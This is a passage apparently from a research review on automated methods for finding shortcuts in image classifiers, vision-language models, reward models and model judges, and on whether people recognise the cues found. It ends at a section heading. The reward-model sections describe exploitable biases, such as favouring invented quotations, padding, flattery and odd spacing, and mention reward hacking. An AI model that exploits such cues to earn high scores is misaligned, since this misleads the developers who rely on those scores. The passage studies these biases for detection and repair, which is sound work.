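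Both are at most new examples of objects that appear alongside a class in the real world. The photographs show that the mistakes occur without the predicted object, but nobody removed the counter or the hat to check whether it was the cause. Other failures were ordinary errors. The detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and the captioning model misidentified oven mitts. The classifier also often called lemon tea "consommé", perhaps only because tea looks like clear soup.

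It is harder to tell whether the bugs AdaVision found were outside existing checklists, because computer vision had no established framework for open-ended testing at the time. In a survey after the study, 84.6 percent of participants said they couldn't have found the bugs with their existing tools. This is weaker evidence than a list, written before the search, of the bugs people expected.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that automatically groups a classifier's errors and describes each group. They collected new photographs to match 30 descriptions from each program. The classifier failed on 28.5 percent of the pictures for AdaVision's descriptions and on 7 to 9 percent for Domino's, depending on how Domino's descriptions were generated. Those figures leave out the many Domino descriptions that were nonsense or named the wrong object. The comparison somewhat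 favours AdaVision because its descriptions were the ones with the most failures during the search, but it suggests that the failures AdaVision found would recur on new pictures.

### Drawing, captioning and drawing again

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, removed the person from most of the loop. Their program asks Imagen, Google's image generator, for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and keeps the pictures that a classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes these pictures, and Imagen draws new ones from the captions. A caption z points to a problem with class y if

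P(error | z, y) > P(error | y)

Pictures that match the caption must cause more errors than ordinary pictures of the class. The program then tests each sentence of the caption separately and drops adjectives to find a shorter description that still causes errors.

The researchers picked three true labels at random and chose one wrong label for each by hand. They did not suggest any cues. For ResNet-50, the search returned the following:

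| True label | Wrong label | Sentence added | Rate of wrong label before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | The background is green | 0.00022 percent | 0.0032 percent |
| Fly | Bee | It is on a flower | 0.0014 percent | 0.72 percent |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | It is in a net | 0.00047 percent | 1.73 percent |

The relative increases are large, but the failures remain rare. Even with a green background, the classifier mistakes a Persian cat for a snow leopard about once in 31,000 pictures. Measuring the original rate for cats took 9.1 million generated pictures.

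The flower is probably a shortcut, but flowers often appear with bees, so it is at most a new instance of a known kind of shortcut. Comparing captions that differ by one sentence resembles an intervention, but it is less controlled than editing a picture, because the generator might also draw a more bee-like fly when the prompt mentions a flower. The net is less clearly a shortcut, since it looks like a chainlink fence and the classifier may have named the wrong object in the picture. Wiles and colleagues make a similar distinction between relying on the flower and failing to recognise that the crayfish is the main subject.

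A check on real photographs used 30 pictures from Google Image Search for each description. None of the ordinary fly pictures were classified as "bee", compared with two of the pictures of flies on flowers. The number of crayfish pictures classified as "chainlink fence" rose from none to four when the crayfish was shown with a net. These numbers are small, but the differences are in the same direction as in tests with two other image generators.

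A larger check covered 36 further pairs of labels, using up to 100 photographs for each description and five versions of ResNet-50. The expected error increased on real photographs for six pairs. For example, the models labelled flying robins "hummingbird" 10.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, neither set of photographs produced the expected error.

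The researchers also searched the training data for the source of some errors. In one generated picture, a classifier mistook a mushroom for a snail. The ten training pictures that the classifier represented most like this one were all of snails, with features such as human skin and grass in the background. The most similar mushroom pictures had neither. This comparison is better evidence of a shortcut than the error alone because it shows a possible cue in the data, but it doesn't establish whether the skin or the grass mattered.

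### DASH: objects that aren't there

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, sometimes report objects that are absent. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for groups of similar photographs that cause this mistake. They tested three models on 380 objects, asking "Can you see a [object] in this image?"

One version of their search, DASH-LLM, asks a language model for 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a model about each object. It tells the language model to think of spurious features and not to mention the object. The other version, DASH-OPT, starts from the same descriptions but adjusts the input C to an image generator to minimise

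−log P("Yes" | image(C)) − log(1 − P(object detected | image(C)))

The first term falls as the vision-language model becomes more likely to answer "Yes", and the second falls as a separate object detector becomes more confident that the object is absent. Together they push the generator towards pictures that lack the object but still lead the model to answer "Yes".

DASH uses the generated pictures only as search queries. For each query, it retrieves 20 real images from ReLAION-5B, a web collection related to LAION-5B, and keeps those for which the model outputs "Yes" and the detector detects no object. It then fetches 50 similar images for each image it kept, removes near-duplicates and groups those that also cause the mistake.

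| Model | Groups found by DASH-LLM | Groups found by DASH-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 2,001 | 3,229 |

The groups contain about 950,000 images in all. The number of distinct finds is lower, because the two versions can find the same thing. For the object "dam", for example, both found waterfalls and stretches of water.

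People checked ten images for each object from DASH-OPT's results on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2 percent of them, and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous, such as a close-up of a flat surface that might be a coffee table. Most of the reported mistakes are therefore genuine. Models that the search hadn't used also made some of these mistakes, on an average of 11 percent of the images for Llama 3.2 and up to 60 percent for another model. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

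The likely shortcuts that DASH-LLM found are usually easy to explain. Models wrongly reported fireboats in images of water cannons, cellos in images of sheet music and ptarmigans in images of mountainsides. Both earlier searches of ImageNet classifiers had already reported the water jet as a shortcut for fireboats. Neuhaus and Hein had worked on one of those searches, and 100 of the 380 objects came from its Spurious ImageNet test set.

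DASH-OPT found stranger failures, returning pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench for "dam", and beads for "leopard". Augustin and colleagues suggest that "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, might explain the "leopard" result, although the beads in the pictures don't have that pattern. No one has established which cues cause these failures, so for now they count as errors, not shortcuts.

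The wording of the question also affects the answer. Across 11 wordings, PaliGemma still answered "Yes" for 71.6 percent of its images on average, but the rate fell to 31 percent for "Is [object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. Some models are also more likely than others to answer "Yes" whether or not the object is present. A wrong "Yes" may therefore be partly due to the wording or this general tendency, and not only to a shortcut in the picture.

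### An agent that tests its own explanation

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a program that names a visual cue a model may rely on and then tests its conclusion. If SAIA concludes that a model responds more strongly to teddy bears in educational settings, it generates images of teddy bears in those settings, which should score high, and images of teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low. It lets other features vary within each group.

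If the scores match the prediction well enough, SAIA returns its conclusion. Otherwise, it looks for attributes in the pictures that might explain the difference and forms a new hypothesis. It repeats this cycle at most ten times. SAIA combines surfacing, recognition and a form of confirmation, whereas DASH leaves people to work out what a group of pictures has in common.

A successful prediction shows that SAIA's description is useful, but not that it identifies the exact cue. A picture of a classroom may include desks, bright colours and alphabet posters, any of which could raise the score. Someone would have to vary these separately to find out which mattered, then repeat the comparison on photographs to check that the effect isn't peculiar to generated images.

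### What generators miss and what they get wrong

A generator rarely produces what was rare in its training data. Wiles and colleagues' automatic search found that green backgrounds led the classifier to label Persian cats "snow leopard," but it missed snow, probably because the generator seldom puts Persian cats in snow unless prompted to. When they tested snow themselves, the classifier made this error 0.016 percent of the time, five times as often as with green backgrounds. A person who knew where snow leopards live could have guessed that snow was the stronger cue.

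Language models also favour associations that people have written about. They can readily suggest sheet music as a cue for a cello, but the associations they suggest are likely to be known already. DASH-OPT can find less familiar ones because the target model's answers guide its search, though it still needs enough similar photographs in ReLAION-5B to form a group. Retrieval is less suitable for specialised fields. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not cover medical or satellite images well, and that CLIP probably represents them less accurately.

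A search that works through captions also misses cues that are hard to put into words. In one generated picture, the researchers could easily see why the classifier had mistaken a crayfish for a chainlink fence. The caption instead mentioned the crayfish's orange colour and two antennae, so new pictures generated from it would not reproduce the cause of the error.

Generators also make mistakes that look like failures of the target model. When Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 generated pictures, 3.95 percent didn't show the requested class and 1.45 percent showed something from a different family of objects. Even low rates like these can distort the results, because the search selects pictures on which the label and the classifier disagree. Suppose a generator draws the wrong kind of object in 145 of 10,000 pictures, and the classifier names those objects correctly but makes 50 real mistakes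 on the rest. The search would record all 195 pictures as failures of the classifier, though about three-quarters of them would be the generator's mistakes.

Comparing error rates with and without a caption doesn't fully separate the classifier's errors from the generator's, because the caption can cause the generator's mistake. Given a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, the generator produced an image with a lemon but no visible saltshaker. If that image is still labeled as a saltshaker, the search results could wrongly suggest that lemons make the classifier overlook saltshakers.

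Generated pictures can also misrepresent how common something is. About 9 percent of the generated crayfish were blue, although only about one in 10,000 is blue in nature. A failure on blue crayfish would be real, but it would matter much less in practice than the generated pictures suggest.

The classifier labelled 75 percent of generated white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball" and 42 percent of generated white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog", but it made neither error on photographs from Google Images. Wiles and colleagues presume that they had too few photographs. That could explain missing an error that occurs once in a thousand pictures, but not errors as frequent as these. Either the photographs didn't match the descriptions or the classifier was responding to something peculiar to the generated images, and it is hard to tell which. Neither error should count as a shortcut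 until someone tests the classifier on photographs that do match.

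## Cues that reward models and model judges favour

A reward model reads a request and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. In the usual design, the difference between two scores gives the chance that people would prefer the first answer:

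P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance.

A model judge is a language model that developers ask to pick the better of two answers. Developers use judges to rank models, build benchmarks and select training data.

A shortcut in an image classifier produces wrong labels, but one in a reward model can also spread to the language models trained with it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this training approximates:

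new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training follows the reward. If β is 1 and a cue adds 2 points, an answer with the cue becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the same answer without it. An answer that the language model almost never writes stays rare even with this increase, so the trained model never learns some cues. A judge's shortcuts spread through the rankings and training data that developers produce with it.

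### Cues on record before the searches

People had documented at least four cues in reward models before the searches described below:

- length, which Singhal and colleagues studied in 2023
- agreement with the user, which Sharma and colleagues reported in the same year
- confident tone, which Leng and colleagues tested by adding confidence ratings to answers
- formatting such as bold text, lists and emojis, which Zhang and colleagues examined in 2025

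In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs as a separate cue. Model judges were known to respond to length, gender and the order of the two answers, and to prefer their own writing.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of several of these cues on five reward models. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions the models could answer correctly by themselves, the models favoured agreement with the user in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

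Longer answers no longer always score higher. The researchers lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest of the five models gave the long versions higher scores, but several newer ones gave them lower scores and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A list of suspected cues should therefore state whether each one raises or lowers the score.

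A reward model has no classes, but the grading rule can use "answers that score highly" instead. A cue then counts as a rediscovery if someone had already reported it for a general-purpose reward model.

### A search that uses a judge as referee

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched Skywork-V2-8B, which led a prominent ranking of reward models at the time. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code and brainstorming TikTok videos, and had language models write requests on each. The search then has four steps:

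1. Six language models answer the requests, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares answers to the same request and proposes features that separate high scores from low ones.
3. An editing model adds each feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
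4. The program keeps features that the reward model likes and the judge dislikes, asks for variations on them, and repeats the third step.

For a feature A, the researchers calculate

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

and J(A), the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with A. The feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

The researchers don't tell the feature-proposing model that they are looking for biases in a reward model, since it might then repeat biases from its training data instead of finding new ones. They also show it the scores reversed, so that the answers the reward model likes look like bad ones. This steers the proposals towards features that people may dislike.

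The search tested 320 candidates for each of 20 topics, or 6,400 in all. Statistical filters and a manual check left 17 candidates, from seven topics. On requests not used in the search, ten of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge.

The candidates that reached this test included ending with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously, and putting three spaces between words. Wang and colleagues found the triple spacing most surprising. It descended from a much more ordinary candidate:

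| Round | Feature | Average change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6 percent |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0 percent |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22 percent |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3 percent |

The first candidate came from a typing error in one sampled answer. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a search that only ranked the features of existing answers would have missed the cue. The researchers then tested triple spaces on the other topics and found the same preference for most, but not all, conversational requests.

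Triple spacing is an unexpected find, and the edits confirm that it affects the score, but it may not be a shortcut. To be one, it would have to accompany high-rated answers in the training data, and nobody has shown that it does. The reward model may instead respond strangely to text unlike anything it was trained on, much as an image classifier mistook a whale with a baseball for a shark. Unless someone finds a link between triple spacing and high ratings in the training data, the cue gets none of the three grades.

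The model also favours made-up evidence. For questions about events that never happened, the search proposed adding a short quotation from a named official. People suspected this was part of a broader pattern, so they wrote and tested a more general description, "specific hallucinated details". Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the edited version only 15.6 percent of the time.

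The paper's abstract lists hallucination as both a previously reported cue and a novel one. The general preference for hallucination is a rediscovery, and the invented quotation is at most a new example of it.

The search also misses any bias that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shares with the reward model, because J(A) then stays above 0.5 and the program discards the feature. The researchers consider the choice of judge fairly unimportant as long as it is capable and broadly shares human values. They print edited answers so that readers can check the reported biases, but these examples don't show any biases that the search missed.

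To test the proposal step, Wang and colleagues planted three cues in a reward model's scores: section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure". The proposer could find a planted cue even when random noise largely hid its effect. It did best when only some of the sampled answers had the cue. Cues that appear in nearly all answers or almost none are therefore easier to miss, although later rounds can find some of the rare ones, as they did with triple spacing.

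### RewardExplainer and its six mechanisms

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They call each explanation a mechanism, meaning a specific behaviour that an editor could add or remove, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

The explainer first learned to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then produced several sets of mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs. A program tested every mechanism by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Further training taught the explainer to prefer mechanisms that passed both tests.

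In one example, RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave 4.8 to a long answer that worked through the steps and arrived at v = 24, and 2.4 to a short one that gave v = 4 with "Confidence: 95%". The explainer's hypothesis was that the step-by-step explanation raised the score. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

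To look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues ran the trained explainer on 50 pairs. They kept a mechanism only if the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair and the mechanism had passed both editing tests. The first condition is a sensible way to avoid cues that really make answers better. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the surviving mechanisms into six. The paper gives no count of the candidates before or after the filtering.

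The editing test is fairly weak evidence for any single mechanism. A mechanism passes if both scores move even slightly in the expected direction on one pair. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of mechanisms would pass. In a separate evaluation on RM-Mistral-7B, 43 to 45 percent of the explainer's mechanisms passed, compared with 38 percent of those written by GPT-4o without the extra training. The explainer does better than chance, but some mechanisms will pass by luck.

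The search was also guided towards shortcuts that were already suspected. The instructions to GPT-4o named several: length, redundancy, formatting, structure, prestige language, confidence and validation. About a fifth of the training pairs came from two collections built around reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving good answers. The explanations are open-ended in form, as He and colleagues describe them, but the explainer learned from GPT-4o, which had been given this list.

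| Mechanism | Closest documented cue | Named in the instructions? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that adds little | Length | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Formal or technical wording | Technical vocabulary, a candidate in Wang and colleagues' search | Yes | At most a new instance |
| Repeating the user's details or feelings | Agreement with the user | Partly, as validation | At most a new instance |
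| Adding neighbouring topics | Length | No | At most a new instance |
| Forceful wording | Confident tone | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Precise uncertainty ranges | Stated confidence | Partly, as confidence | At most a new instance |

Repeating the user's details is the cue most likely to be new. It differs from agreeing with the user, because an answer can repeat what someone said and then contradict it. But it is a match between parts of the input, like the shared words in sentence pairs, so it belongs to a documented kind of shortcut.

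The preference for uncertainty ranges may be another form of the known preference for stated confidence. The paper's example adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, which sounds more confident than doubtful, so the result may not contradict the finding that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

Length could also explain more than one row of the table. He et al. illustrate all six mechanisms by rewriting the same six-word sentence. Four of the rewrites have 18 to 24 words, and only the formal and forceful ones stay short. Under the editing instructions, unrelated features, including length, should stay the same, but adding neighbouring topics without adding words is hard. A comparison with equally long additions of another sort would separate the effect of length from that of the added content.

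Some evidence suggests that the six mechanisms matter as a group. The researchers inserted them into the worse answers of existing pairs and trained RM-Mistral-7B to keep preferring the better answers. Its score on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the gain came from additional training of any kind. The test covers known types of reward hacking, so it can't show whether any mechanism was new.

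### Searching for biases in judges

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in model judges by analysing how they explain their wrong choices. The search starts with a library of seven known biases. A larger language model, the teacher, rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases. Whenever the judge then picks the wrong answer, the program prompts it to justify the choice and then elaborate on its justification. The teacher identifies the biases behind these explanations and merges duplicates.

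To validate a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a test whose questions have objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the library and the search repeats, up to four times. The researchers tested seven judges and validated between 14 and 48 biases for each. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. The researchers report that neither longer answers nor altered conclusions explain the effect.

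Any rise in the error rate counts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge with 48 validated biases, chose wrongly 48.6 percent of the time on the original test, which is close to guessing. For such a judge, a rewrite with no real effect would raise the error rate about half the time. Lai and colleagues take the smaller counts for stronger judges as a sign of greater stability, but chance may have inflated the count for the weakest judge.

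BiasScope counts a bias as novel if it is absent from its own library, which is a much lower standard than being absent from the literature. Its two main examples are a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that exactly match a source text. The preference for novelty reads like an entry from a list of human biases, which a language model can propose from its training data. The preference for exact matches resembles the word-overlap shortcut in sentence pairs and is at most a new instance of it. BiasScope also swaps the order of some answers to cancel out position bias, so it isn't designed to find position cues.

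### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Exhaustive token search is simpler and doesn't involve asking a language model for ideas. A program gives a reward model a question and has it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. Christian and several of the same colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and applied it to ten leading reward models.

One question used in the search was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Nobody had programmed the search to compare love with freedom, and people recognised the difference in its results.

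To measure that difference, Christian and colleagues' 2026 study used published word lists that experts had sorted into agency words, such as "success", and communion words, such as "friends". They tested the same ten models with 54 variations of the question. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

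To find the source, the researchers compared the original language models before any reward training. Simply comparing the logarithms of their probabilities produced junk, because two tiny probabilities can differ by a huge factor. They therefore weighted each difference by how likely the models were to produce the token:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. They checked this measure by training a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than the alternatives did. Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

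The difference also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. The image classifiers in earlier sections tended to share shortcuts when trained on the same data, but reward models trained on the same data can respond to different cues because they started from different language models. A team should therefore search each reward model for shortcuts separately.

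This finding gets none of the three grades, because the question has no right answer and neither preference is a shortcut. But it shows how searches and designed tests can work together. The open search found two words, and the later study used fixed lists to establish the broader pattern behind them.

Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, offer another way to search for cues without listing candidates first. Movva and colleagues used them in 2025 to describe what people prefer in preference data. This work describes people's choices rather than the cues a reward model uses.

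Researchers who applied the method to reward models had less success. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) thought their version was unlikely to find spurious features across a large dataset on its own, because it had missed some features that affect reward. Wang and colleagues searched for undesirable features that raise the reward and found that this worked less well than asking a language model, though they still consider the approach worth studying.

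### New cues that began as suspicions

Besides measuring known biases, Fein and colleagues report two that they call novel in reward models. Neither came from an automated search.

Researchers had already shown that language models favour answers in certain positions in a list, and Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models share this position bias. They moved the correct option among positions A to D and also tried lists in ordinary sentences. All five reward models did, with differences of 2 to 28 percent between positions. The oldest model strongly favoured the last option.

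They also tried to remove the bias from inside the models. They found the direction p in a model's internal activity that separated examples with the cue from examples without it, then subtracted the part of the activity h that lay along it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here p has length 1. This reduced the differences between positions for three of the models. Together with the results from reordering the options, this reduction is good evidence that these models respond to position. Position was already a known cue in language models and judges, so this is a new instance of a known cue.

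The second is sensitivity to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suspected that a reward model might favour the writing styles in its training data, partly because others had found that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model, subtracted the answer's typical predictability to nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. A correlation of zero would mean that the reward was unrelated to that model's style.

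The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. This is another cue that is a property of the whole input. Nobody rewrote the same answer in another model's style, so the correlations may arise because some styles go with better answers.

The searches by Wang, He and Lai and their colleagues would have struggled to find this cue, because they need candidates that a language model can describe and an editor can add to an answer. It is easy to calculate whether an answer is more predictable to Qwen than to other models, but hard to turn that property into an editing instruction. Fein and colleagues could test the cue because they already suspected it and designed a way to measure it.

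## Whether people recognise the shortcut a search turns up

People can miss a shortcut that a search turns up, or confidently describe the wrong thing. In several of the successful cases so far, the people reading the output already knew something that helped them recognise the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for instance, had added the aeroplane borders themselves.

Two experiments tested people without that advantage. Johnson and colleagues showed students groups of a model's errors and checked whether the students described the groups correctly. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in models and asked people whether they would recommend those models for use.

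### How Domino and PlaneSpot form slices

Johnson and colleagues tested two algorithms that search for slices, or groups of similar inputs with many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced one of them in *Domino* (2022). The other, PlaneSpot, comes from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Both take a trained model and a set of labelled pictures, and both work in three steps:

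1. Turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. Domino takes the numbers from CLIP. PlaneSpot takes them from the last hidden layer of the model under examination and compresses them to two, which makes each picture a point on a flat map.
2. Cluster the pictures, taking errors into account. Domino clusters on the picture's numbers, its true label and the model's prediction. PlaneSpot adds the model's confidence in the right answer to the map as a third coordinate.
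3. Rank the clusters and show the worst ones to a person.

In PlaneSpot, the clustering therefore works on points of the form

(x, y, w × confidence)

where x and y are the position on the map and w sets how much the confidence counts. Without the third coordinate, a cluster might contain all the giraffes standing near trees, whether the model had found them or not. With it, the giraffes that the model missed tend to separate from the rest.

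The two algorithms also rank clusters differently. PlaneSpot multiplies a cluster's error rate by its number of errors. A cluster of 50 pictures with 20 errors scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, and a cluster of 10 pictures with 8 errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the larger cluster comes first. Domino ranks clusters by the gap between the model's predictions and the true labels, and would probably put the smaller one first.

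### Why a slice is not yet a shortcut

A slice can contain only the exceptions to a shortcut, and these often have a missing cue in common. In the X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered, the missing cue was a chest drain.

A slice may also have nothing to do with a shortcut. One of PlaneSpot's slices in the Johnson study showed broccoli on pizza, which the model often failed to detect. The model may have learned to expect broccoli next to other vegetables, which would be a shortcut. But broccoli on a pizza is small and partly covered in cheese, so a model that looked only at the broccoli could miss it too. Someone would have to change the food around the broccoli without changing the broccoli itself to tell these explanations apart.

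The errors in a slice can also mislead people about how the model handles similar pictures. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that correctly handles 90 percent of pictures of zebras with people. An algorithm that looks for errors might return only the other 10 percent. If there were 200 such pictures, a person shown only the 20 errors could accurately describe them as zebras with people and still wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

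### Fifteen people and 60 groups of errors

Johnson and colleagues trained a model to detect objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and planted no errors in it. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's errors, which made 60 groups.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or experience in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of pictures without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each group. For each group, they looked at 20 pictures with the errors outlined in red, wrote a description of where the model did badly, and marked the pictures that fitted it. This produced 180 descriptions.

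The researchers then tested the descriptions on a wider set of pictures. For "people feeding a giraffe", they used CLIP to rank the giraffe pictures by how well each matched the phrase, then inspected the closest matches and kept up to 40 that fitted. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on those pictures than on 100 typical pictures of the object. They left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 suitable pictures. This may have removed some of the more interesting ones, since an unfamiliar cue is likely to be rare.

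Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 70 were correct, or 51 percent.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the main check | 35 percent | 49 percent | 73 percent |
| Correct when compared with all pictures of the object | 20 percent | 41 percent | 53 percent |
| Correct with a stricter method of finding matches | 48 percent | 67 percent | 89 percent |
| Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

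In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. People who looked at random errors were correct about a third of the time, so a few correct descriptions from a new algorithm are not enough to show that the algorithm helped.

The second and third rows show how much the results depend on the method of checking. The overall share of correct descriptions was 37 percent in one alternative check and 68 percent in the other. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest. The model detected the broccoli in 88 percent of the 100 pictures that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58 percent of all broccoli pictures. That 30-point difference is larger than the 20-point gap needed for a description to count as correct. The order of the three methods stayed the same in every check, so it is more reliable than any of the percentages.

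Domino's lead may also be partly due to CLIP, which Domino uses to group pictures and all three checks used to find matching pictures. A group that CLIP can pick out may be easier to find again from a description, regardless of how the model under test handles it.

Johnson and colleagues also asked whether a slice that looks coherent is more likely to lead to a correct description, and found no sign that it is. The correlation between the number of pictures matching a description and its correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60 percent of descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent for all the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. How easily people find a common theme is therefore a poor guide to whether the theme matters, although researchers have often used it as evidence that their algorithm works.

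People also disagreed about what they saw. The three participants all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, and all gave different descriptions for 30 percent. True agreement may be lower, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

People who describe the same slice differently can all be right. In a pilot study, the researchers let people write whatever they liked, and some gave two groups at once, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study required a single group. Plumb and colleagues found that slice algorithms often merge several distinct problems into one slice, so three people may each have correctly described a different part of it. A team can therefore have several people write descriptions separately and test all of them.

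One participant wanted to retrieve other pictures while writing a description, to see how good it was. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing people pictures that fit their description but that the model gets right. In the zebra example, this would expose the mistake at once.

The participants were students looking at familiar objects. A doctor might do better with slices of an X-ray dataset, and someone who had collected the pictures might recognise a cue that a student would miss. The study also measured only whether people could say where the model fails. Identifying the cue that causes the failure is harder, so 73 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often people would recognise a shortcut from Domino's slices.

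### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues studied more directly whether people recognise shortcuts. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, which a model sorted into five age groups. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

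The researchers added the cue to other pictures to confirm which models relied on it (the flawed models) and which did not (the sound ones). They therefore knew that a perfect heatmap for a flawed model should highlight only the tag in a tagged picture.

They compared real heatmaps with this ideal using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover four ways of computing heatmaps.

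| Similarity to a heatmap of the cue alone | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Model ignores the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Model relies on the blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

The second row measures false alarms. A sound model's heatmap should not resemble a picture of the tag, but it often did. One of the four methods, the plain gradient, measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For dogs, it scored 0.76 for the sound models and 0.71 for the flawed ones, so someone looking for a highlighted tag would have judged the wrong model to be flawed. These heatmaps may highlight high-contrast lettering whether or not the model uses it.

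In the third row, by contrast, the models relied on the blur, but their heatmaps barely showed it. Even if a heatmap marked the blur correctly, people might conclude only that the model was using the background, because the blur covers much of the picture and has no distinctive shape.

A user who doesn't know about the cue may also look only at pictures that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the heatmaps of sound and flawed models on pictures without the tag. They conclude that these heatmaps don't reveal the problem. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two sets was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own standard. The heatmaps did differ, but a user with only one model has nothing to compare it with and wouldn't know which differences mattered.

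The same study also examined ACE, an automated search that needs no list of concepts. It proposes them by cutting pictures into segments and clustering similar ones. If the cutting step doesn't isolate a cue, ACE can't surface it, so nobody gets the chance to recognise it. That step separated the tag in just 25 percent of the pictures tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

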